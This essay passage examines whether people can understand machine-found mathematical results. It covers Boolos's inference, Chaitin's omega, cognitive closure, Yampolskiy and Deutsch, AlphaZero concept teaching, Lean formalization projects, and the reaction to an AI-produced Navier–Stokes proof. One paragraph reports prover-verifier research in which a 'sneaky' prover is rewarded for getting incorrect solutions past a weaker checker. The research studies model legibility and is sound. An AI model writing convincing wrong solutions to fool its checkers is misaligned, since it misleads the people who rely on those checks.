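- The number 1 has property D.
- If $x$ has property D, then so does $x+1$.

The conclusion is that $f(5, 5)$ has property D, whatever D is. We find a value of $f$ by applying the first three premises repeatedly. For example, $f(3,3) = f(2, f(3,2)) = f(2, 4) = 16$. The values soon become enormous.

| | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ | $x=4$ |
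|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=1$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $n=2$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| $n=3$ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| $n=4$ | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of three twos is $2^{2^2}$, or 16. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits. The last number in the table, which equals $f(5,3)$, is a tower of 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is far larger.

First-order logic can make general claims about individual things, such as "every number has property D", but not about all properties or sets of those things. The obvious way to prove the conclusion in first-order logic is to work out $f(5,5)$ and then count up to it from 1, using the last premise once for every step. Boolos showed that there is no practical shortcut. Any derivation in a standard textbook system of first-order logic is too long to fit in the universe, because it has at least as many symbols as the last number in the table (Ketland,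 2025, *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*).

Second-order logic can also talk about sets, and this makes a short proof possible. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains $x+1$ whenever it contains $x$. Let N be the set of everything that belongs to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and the proof goes like this:

1. N contains 1, so it also contains 2, 3, 4 and 5.
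2. By the last two premises, the things with property D form an inductive set. So everything in N has property D.
3. Take any row of the table, with a column for each member of N. The row for $n=1$ starts with 2, which is in N, and each later entry is two more than the one before, so the whole row is in N.
4. Now suppose that all of row $n$ is in N. The next row also starts with 2. By the third premise, each later entry in it is an entry from row $n$, in the column numbered by the entry just before it. If that number is in N, so is the new entry. So the whole of the next row is in N.
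5. Therefore every row numbered by a member of N lies entirely in N. That includes $f(5,5)$, which therefore has property D.

Nobody has to calculate $f(5,5)$, or even know roughly how big it is. Ketland breaks a version of this proof into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks each one quickly. *A Lost Proof* points out that Boolos's example is one of a family. If 5 is replaced with large enough numbers, the first-order proof exceeds any chosen limit, while the higher-order proof still takes about a page.

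Boolos concluded that a standard system of first-order logic can't be a good model of how people recognise what follows from what, because they can see that his inference is valid.

### What a new concept can do

The short proof depends on the concept of an inductive set. Someone without it would have only the long derivation and might reasonably conclude that no creature could understand why $f(5,5)$ has property D. So the length of a proof in one formal system is poor evidence that people can't grasp the theorem. The same caution applies to the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, which is written in a language even poorer than first-order logic. You can express in that language that a particular number is red, but you can't express a statement about all numbers. A short proof in richer terms may exist, though nobody has found one.

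Finding the right concept can be the hardest part of a proof. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to several automatic provers for higher-order logic. None could solve it unaided. But when people supplied definitions of an inductive set and of what it means for $f(x,y)$ to belong to all such sets, several provers found the lemmas on their own and finished the proof. A single definition combining the two was even faster, with one prover needing only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes people supplying the definition by hand.

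New concepts also come with new assumptions. Boolos's short proof assumes that a set exists for each of the conditions it uses, such as "belongs to every inductive set". Few mathematicians would object to that, and a first-order system with suitable axioms about sets could give a similar proof. But no fixed collection of concepts and axioms shortens every proof. The sentence about $10^{100}$ symbols can be rewritten for any consistent system people adopt, so every such system has theorems with no readable proof in it. For any one of these theorems, a stronger system might have a readable proof, provided that people have good reason to trust its axioms.

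### Chaitin's irreducible truths

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin thinks that some truths have no reason simpler than themselves. In his 2006 *Scientific American* article *The Limits of Reason*, he argues that "comprehension is compression". A theory explains data only if it is a program shorter than the data it produces. A theory as long as the data would explain nothing, because any data, however random, has a theory of that length.

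His example is a number he calls omega. Suppose a computer reads a program one bit at a time, and we toss a coin to choose each bit. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. In Chaitin's toy case, only the programs 110, 11100 and 11110 ever halt, so

$$\Omega = \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{32} = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

which is 0.0011 in binary. For a real universal computer, omega is just as definite a number, but no program can calculate all its digits.

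Anyone who knew the first 1,000 bits of omega could solve the halting problem for every program of up to 1,000 bits. They would run all possible programs for longer and longer, adding each program's share of omega to a running total when it halted. Eventually the first 1,000 bits of the total would match those of omega. Any program of up to 1,000 bits that was still running would then never halt, because halting would push the total above omega. But solving the halting problem for all those programs takes a program of nearly 1,000 bits, so a program that produces the first 1,000 bits of omega can't be much shorter than that.

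The same is true of proofs, for much the same reason as in Legg's theorem about predictors. A formal system whose axioms and rules take 1,000 bits to write down can determine only about 1,000 bits of omega. To determine more, mathematicians would have to add roughly as many bits of new axioms, and Chaitin concludes that the bits of omega are true for no reason.

Chaitin's phrase goes beyond the theorem. Koskensilta (2006), in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, reports the logician Torkel Franzén's complaint that the phrase has no clear meaning in mathematics. A bit of omega is 1 or 0 because certain programs halt and others do not, which seems to be a reason, though not a short one. Crowell (2006), in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, notes that in his book, Chaitin is more cautious than in his article and admits that his interpretation is controversial.

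Nobody has shown that any result people cared about beforehand is irreducible in this way. According to Plus' *Meta Math*, Chaitin admits that he once thought Fermat's Last Theorem was an unprovable fact, but Andrew Wiles and colleagues then proved it. Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis each amount to a claim that some program never halts, so enough bits of omega would settle either one. Omega is incompressible as a whole, but it encodes the answers to many separate questions, and some of those answers follow from ordinary axioms.

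A theorem that a machine derives from ordinary axioms can't be irreducible in Chaitin's sense. The axioms and rules fit in a fairly short program, and given the theorem's statement, that program will find a derivation if it runs long enough. Chaitin says that only the program's length matters, not its running time. Ignoring running time makes compression a doubtful measure of comprehension. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the result of perfect play, but someone who knows only the rules doesn't know what that result is. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy as well as in practice. It matters here because people need explanations they can use in the time they have.

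### Cognitive closure

A person may also fail to understand something because she can't form the concepts it requires. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to" an understanding of that theory. Monkeys, for example, can presumably never form the concept of an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason to expect that humans, who are also products of evolution, can form every concept a true theory might need.

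McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only of what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms, so melting would always be a mystery to it, even though nothing about melting is miraculous. McGinn believes that people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, but that we can't find this property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He adds that a full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience of echolocation, and that we couldn't understand this theory because we have never had that experience and can't grasp what it is like.

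The argument about bats assumes that nobody can understand a theory of an experience without having had something like it. A defender of science could reply that we might have a theory that predicts exactly which experiences a bat can tell apart, and explains why, even if we never know what those experiences feel like.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of one. Physicists can't picture a particle that is in two places at once, yet they have equations that describe such particles accurately. So even if McGinn is right that we could not make intuitive sense of any true theory of consciousness, we might still discover one.

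This objection seems good, but it doesn't settle whether people can understand what they discover. A physicist who can't picture a particle in two places can still predict what happens if someone changes the experiment, so she passes a test of understanding. The first readers of the Riemann hypothesis proof had an accurate text but couldn't state its main idea. Vlerick and Boudry wouldn't count having the text as understanding, because they think understanding requires a coherent network of ideas about the subject.

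Boolos's inference suggests what cognitive closure to a proof would be like. A mind that could never form the concept of an inductive set would understand his premises and conclusion and could check any step of the long derivation, but it could never understand the short proof. Some machine proofs may rely on concepts that people are equally unable to form. But people have repeatedly acquired concepts their ancestors lacked, so nobody having a concept today is weak evidence that nobody can form it.

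### Yampolskiy's argument about advanced AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that some decisions of advanced AI systems must be beyond human understanding. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of certain decisions is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

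Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. If the bank explains a refusal with the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also affected the decision. If it gives all hundred facts and all the network's weights, it has handed over a copy of the network instead of an explanation. Yampolskiy adds a counting argument that no method can shorten every string of bits without losing information, so some decisions will have no explanation shorter than the full record of how the system made them.

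Yampolskiy's argument depends mainly on demanding 100% accuracy and treating any omission as an inaccuracy. The bank could say, "We would have approved your application if your income had been 10% higher." That could be exactly true, and the applicant would understand it, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. An explanation doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the thing it explains. By Yampolskiy's standard, a cook couldn't explain why the soup boiled over without describing every molecule in the pan. We also can't conclude much about actual AI systems from the counting argument, since it shows only that some possible strings are incompressible.

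Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has only finitely many states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. But the number of states is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A child who understands carrying can understand a mileage counter, even one with enough wheels to have more possible readings than a brain has states.

He then argues from Gödel that if an AI's decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and their explanations to proofs, some decisions will have no explanation, because some true conjectures have no proof. He concedes that translating decisions into conjectures might not preserve what the decisions are about. The argument has a further problem, because a system that reaches a decision does so in finitely many steps, and the record of those steps proves that it made that decision. The claim that the decision was the best one might still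 lack a proof.

Adults often can't explain things to small children without simplifying or lying. Yampolskiy's strongest argument is that the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult might be just as large. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ scores compare people with one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score. Still, people differ greatly in what they can learn, and even the best mathematicians have limited attention and memory. This makes it plausible that some machine reasoning will be too hard for everyone, but this is a prediction about future systems rather than a proven limit.

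### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any truths are beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he claims that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* links the claim to the theory of computation. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, limited only by its memory and speed, and engineers can always add more of both. If the human brain is universal in this way, no other mind can do anything different in kind.

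*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from the book about the claim that another intelligence could understand what we can't. If the claim is based on that intelligence's greater speed and memory, Deutsch replies that we can use computers to help us, as we have long used pencil and paper. If it means that no such help would be enough, he says it amounts to claiming that the world isn't explicable, and he compares it with believing in the gods of Greek myth.

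He was replying partly to the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with Rees, arguing that we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But we didn't evolve to understand quantum theory either, and people discovered it, so we can't infer our limits from our origins alone.

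The comparison with Greek gods is unfair to McGinn, because he insists that what we can't understand is part of nature. A chimpanzee's failure to understand electrons doesn't make electrons supernatural. Deutsch argues more convincingly that anyone could use "this is beyond us" to excuse any failure, and that people who believe it too early will stop looking for an explanation.

Even if brains can run any program, Deutsch also needs a reason to think that they can understand any explanation. An old pocket computer could run any program if it had enough memory, but it doesn't explain anything.

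### Following the steps

The pencil-and-paper argument is supposed to fill that gap. Turing designed his machines to imitate a person calculating by fixed rules, so a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation by hand. If a superhuman machine reaches its conclusions by computation, that person could follow every step of its reasoning.

An obvious objection is that someone could follow every step of Boolos's long derivation and still have no idea why the conclusion had to be true. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room answering Chinese messages by following a book of rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, people outside might think that someone in the room speaks Chinese, but the man is only moving symbols around. A reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*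 made a similar point about a function like Boolos's. He said that with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, he could calculate one of its enormous values, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result.

The reply that a person and her notes understand the argument together doesn't address whether she understands it herself. The combined system might understand a proof, but if she can't say what the main idea is, people still can't learn it from her.

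A better reply is that mathematicians use paper to keep track of results while they look for patterns, and then think with the patterns. Someone who fills in the first rows of Boolos's table will probably notice that the second row contains powers of 2 and the third contains towers of 2s. She may then realise that she always gets another whole number, however large, which is close to the idea of the short proof. Following steps gives her material for working out an explanation, though it isn't itself understanding.

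This reply supports Deutsch only if every computation worth understanding contains a pattern that people can notice. Some may contain no pattern shorter than the computation itself, and others may have a pattern that involves too many things at once. Another reader of the same discussion pointed out that people have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains like computers, so a difference in quantity can limit which ideas they can have. One commenter thought he could come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain until it became part of his mind. But his improved self might be unable to explain things to his present self, just as he couldn't explain semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten.

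### Limits of principle, of lifespan and memory, and of effort

People who say that nobody can understand a result may mean that unlimited time, paper and patience wouldn't help. McGinn's cognitive closure is the clearest example of such a limit in principle. The bits of Chaitin's omega are also out of reach in principle, but for every computer as well as for humans. Vlerick and Boudry wouldn't call this cognitive closure, because they use the term only when the obstacle comes from the human mind. They compare cases like omega to the regions beyond the edge of the visible universe, which no creature on Earth could observe, however clever.

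Many results are hard to understand for the more ordinary reason that people have limited lifespans and memories. The proof about Pythagorean triples, for example, would take far longer than a lifetime to read. Yampolskiy notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. People can write the rest down, but that doesn't help someone see how fifty facts fit together if she can attend to only seven at once. A good concept helps more, because it turns many facts into one item. A group can also divide a long proof among its members, although perhaps none of them will then understand all of it.

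People could understand some other results, but nobody has made the effort. A mathematician could read the compact version of the Riemann hypothesis proof within months, but she might decide that other work was a better use of her time. If everyone made the same choice, nobody would understand the proof, even though many people could.

It can be hard for an outside observer to tell which limit people have reached. Reading Alpöge's proof seemed likely to take a lifetime until the compact version made it possible with effort. The change is even greater for Boolos's inference, which has one derivation too large to fit in the universe and another that fits on a page.

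It would be much harder to establish that some truths are beyond human understanding in principle. Suppose the best mathematicians spent years on a short proof and could check every line, but never managed to state its idea or use its method elsewhere. That would be some evidence that they were cognitively closed to it. But they might only be missing a concept that someone would think of a century later. Deutsch's view is no easier to confirm, because people's success in finding explanations so far doesn't show that they will find all the others.

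## How people have learned from machine results

Researchers can test what a person learns from a particular machine result, though not whether people could understand every truth. They began with chess, where a computer can work out the best moves in some positions with certainty and a player's attempts to find them are easy to score.

### Two bishops against a knight

In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to calculate perfect play for chess endings in which White has a king and two bishops and Black has a king and a knight. Books had long taught that Black could draw by reaching a certain defensive set-up. Thompson found that White can usually force a win, though it can take up to 66 moves.

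The calculation runs backwards:

1. List every possible position of the pieces, and mark those that White has already won.
2. Mark each position in which White is to move and can reach a marked one.
3. Mark each position in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to a marked one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new position gets a mark.

The round in which a position gets its mark shows how long the win takes. Anyone with the finished database can look up the best move in any position. But the database contains no reasons for the moves, so a player could play through all 66 moves of the longest win without knowing what White is trying to do.

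John Roycroft, perhaps the world's leading endgame scholar, studied this ending using the database and later took a test. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending, even with every correct answer available. He is only one exceptional expert, and "partial mastery" doesn't specify how much he learned.

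Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose an ending they expected to be even harder, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. This requires a sense of what each group of moves is for, and is a bit like finding the main idea of a proof. Only three grandmasters replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the difficulty of the problem had awed the grandmasters, but some may not have replied for other reasons, such as being busy.

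The two researchers hoped to write programs that would find useful concepts in such databases and teach them to experts. They had noticed that experts can express surprisingly little of their skill as rules and mostly teach apprentices with well-chosen examples. More than thirty years later, another team used examples to teach grandmasters what a machine had learned.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

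AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to explore possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for ideas that human players lacked:

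1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had probably learned something late in its training that mattered in those positions.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger along the good line. They called this pattern a concept.
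3. They trained a much earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept, and kept the concept only if this student got better at new examples.
4. They kept only concepts that fitted patterns from AlphaZero's games better than patterns from human games.

Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. Along the good line, these are (4, 1, 7) then (5, 2, 6). Along a bad line, they are (2, 1, 7) then (3, 3, 6). Only the first number is higher along the good line at both steps, so the concept is whatever that number measures. The real network uses up to 16,384 numbers in a layer, and a concept is a weighted combination of as few of them as possible.

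Choosing a student that did not already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The experiment can therefore show that people are able to learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not that they could learn most of it.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often each player chose AlphaZero's move.

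| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

All four players improved, but the evidence is limited. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If we count each concept once, the published numbers give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues also warn that the second set of puzzles may have been easier or harder than the first, and that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves.

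We can't tell whether the four grandmasters learned particular concepts or just became more willing to play like AlphaZero, because no comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from its games. The researchers did make this comparison when the student was a program, and the program learned the concepts more slowly from random positions than from examples chosen to illustrate them.

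Their comments offer some evidence that they learned more than that. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which justifies the extra bishop move. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever and how White could later use it to open lines. The grandmaster had found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson, and found two of four afterwards.

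Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a training puzzle but did not learn the idea behind it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the same study, describes a later puzzle in which the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply by holding on to extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, that reply was a mistake because it left Black's rook on a bad square. The preprint also mentions that players sometimes wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure.

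Nobody has a good description of most of these concepts. Schut and colleagues summarise one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that their descriptions may miss a lot. A grandmaster may therefore pass the hardest test of understanding, using a concept in new positions, without being able to describe it. The same is probably true of much ordinary chess skill.

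### How Scholze came to understand his own proof

People can also learn by writing out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, and Dustin Clausen proved a difficult theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, part of a theory that makes it easier to use algebra on objects such as the real line. Scholze wasn't entirely sure the proof was right, and wanted someone to formalize it in the proof assistant Lean.

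Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the work, hesitated. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he was afraid he would spend two years on the proof only for other mathematicians to tell him they already knew the theorem, because Scholze had proved it. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance, and Scholze did so in a blog post on 5 December 2020. They called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

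The team reached its first major milestone by June 2021 and finished on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). By the first milestone, Lean had checked the part of the proof that had worried Scholze most. He wrote at the time that when he issued the challenge he had not understood why the argument worked, and that the project had taught him. The key, he wrote, is that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

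A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, and a star is not. The theorem involves shapes like the set of points $(x, y)$ with

$$\sqrt{|x|} + \sqrt{|y|} \le 1$$

The set of points where $\sqrt{|x|} + \sqrt{|y|} \le 1$ is a star with four points. It contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but not the point halfway between them, because $\sqrt{1/2} + \sqrt{1/2}$ is about 1.41, which is more than 1. Convex shapes are usually much easier to work with, so it helps to know that the proof gets rid of the non-convex ones. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace a complicated piece of theory used in the original proof.

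The only evidence of what Scholze learned is his own account, but it is specific. He said he could state a main idea that he had been unable to state before, even though he had written the proof himself.

People, rather than Lean, found that idea, because they had to work through the argument in so much detail. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is therefore a poor guide to what people learn when AI does the formalizing. When Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the result was just as certain, but nobody had to think through the steps, so people had much less chance to learn from them.

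Even in Scholze's project, not everyone needed to understand the whole proof. The volunteers worked from a blueprint, and Lean checked that their pieces fitted together. A Topos Institute (2022) presentation lists as an advantage that contributors "don't need to understand the big picture". This makes large projects easier, but it also means that a group can finish a proof while most of its members understand only their own parts.

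### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, and a large group of volunteers tried a different division of labour to find out how the simplest laws of algebra are related. The symbol $\diamond$ stands for any operation that combines two members of a collection into a member of the same collection, as addition does with whole numbers. Two examples of laws are the commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, and the associative law, $x \diamond (y \diamond z) = (x \diamond y) \diamond z$. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every pair, the group asked whether every operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second.

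The commutative law does not imply the associative law. Taking the average of two numbers is commutative, but combining 0, 0 and 4 gives different results depending on where the brackets go:

$$(0 \diamond 0) \diamond 4 = 0 \diamond 4 = 2 \qquad 0 \diamond (0 \diamond 4) = 0 \diamond 2 = 1$$

Some laws imply all the others. For example, if $x = y \diamond z$ for every $x$, $y$ and $z$, then all members of the collection are equal. The collection therefore has only one member, and every law holds in it.

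By April 2025 the group had settled all 22,028,942 questions and checked the answers in Lean. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that about 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, and the rest follow from those 10,657. For example, if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

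People can learn the methods that settle the 22 million facts, even though nobody could take in each fact separately. The argument about $x = y \diamond z$ works for any law that has $x$ alone on one side and no $x$ on the other. Small multiplication tables, which a computer can try one after another, refute many false implications at once. This is close to Kitcher's idea of understanding as deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument.

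Machine proofs were sometimes the start of human ones. One law in the project is

$$x = (y \diamond x) \diamond ((x \diamond z) \diamond z)$$

The equation also forces the collection to have only one member, though this is far from obvious because $x$ appears on both sides. Every known proof of this had come from a computer. The volunteers improved one of these proofs until people could read it. They also used automatic provers to find which simplifying assumptions they could make while looking for a counterexample by hand.

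Perhaps two dozen of the false implications resisted all the standard methods. The hardest took several months, and several people wrote its refutation in Lean, which needed just over 4,000 lines of code. People had to invent new constructions for such cases, and some of the cases led to new questions. For example, the group came across a family of operations whose finite collections always seem to have either $n^2$ or $2n^2$ members for some whole number $n$, though nobody has proved this.

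It also remains open whether a particular implication holds for finite collections. Bolan and colleagues suspect that it fails, but most of their techniques don't work on it. So they know which case to study next, and that their current methods are not enough.

All this comes from the participants themselves, who had chosen a problem that suited computers and large groups. But it is a good example of people learning from many machine results. The questions were short, anyone could inspect any answer, and volunteers went back to the hard cases instead of just recording them.

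### When the machine writes for nobody

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had few of these advantages. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) mostly believed the result was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

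Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with the help of AI, and they published their preliminary results early because of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster wasn't happy with how their paper was written either, but he said the introduction at least contained all the key ideas. A specialist can start with those ideas and look up the details later. So a person who has followed the work can still explain what matters in a paper, even when AI contributed heavily to it.

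Another approach is to train AI models to write more readable solutions. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained two models against each other on school mathematics problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

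The researchers trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded it for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. After each round, they retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that even a weak checker could follow.

The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training a model only to get the right answers made its solutions harder for people to check, but that model solved more problems than the one trained to write readable solutions.

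The human judges only had to decide whether a solution was correct, not state its main idea or use its method on another problem. Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes would do well on such a test, even though it puzzles many mathematicians who check it. The experiment also showed that the same kind of training can make wrong solutions more convincing.

For research mathematics, a developer could combine this method with Lean. The model would write each proof in both Lean and ordinary language, and earn a higher reward if a weaker model could easily translate the ordinary-language version into Lean. This might prevent mismatches like the one Hansen's team found between OpenAI's paper and its code. It wouldn't guarantee an explanation, because a proof can be easy to translate line by line without showing why it works.

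### Whether results can come too fast

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed it, told NPR that human understanding was what mattered and that answering the question had never been the only aim. He thought the problem could have been a wonderful demonstration of people and AI working together.

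OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and explain new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the statement. The group can help readers understand a proof, but it has no say in how fast the company pursues new results, so it can't give readers time to catch up before the next one.

In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it groups into 372 families of results. According to The Indian Express, it soon withdrew three of them because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. Lean had checked the main results of about 42% of the rest. A mathematician who spent a week on each family would need more than seven years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected that the company was leaving other researchers to do this checking without pay.

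Terence Tao argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that improving problem-solving alone is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but aren't where they want to end up. In his view, people often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. If a machine solves a problem first, they may never make those attempts.

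Some historical cases support Tao. Kempe's attempt to prove the four-colour theorem failed, but every later proof uses his colour swaps. If a computer had settled the theorem in 1878, people might have taken much longer to think of the swaps. Thurston's work on foliations is an even closer parallel, because his rapid success led other mathematicians to leave the field.

But mathematicians can keep exploring a question after they know the answer. They still look for new proofs of old theorems, and once a theorem is verified, they at least know which side of the question to work on. They can also build on a theorem before they know why it is true, just as many have proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. To generalise it, though, they need to know which assumptions matter and what would happen without them. An unreadable proof helps little with this, even if Lean can list every axiom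 it uses.

The mathematician Daniel Litt argues that making sense of existing proofs is itself mathematics. If he is right, a large number of unexplained proofs would give mathematicians more to do. Slijepčević's team in Zagreb did this kind of work when it extracted the theta tower from Alpöge's code. AI may eventually write good explanations too, but people would still have to study them, just as students have to study textbooks on material that others already understand.

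Mathematicians build careers mainly by proving new theorems. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had solved "entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. A young mathematician who switched to explaining those results would risk doing work that other mathematicians didn't value. Commelin had the same worry in 2020. He agreed to spend years on a theorem that everyone already believed only after Scholze had publicly promised that the work was important.
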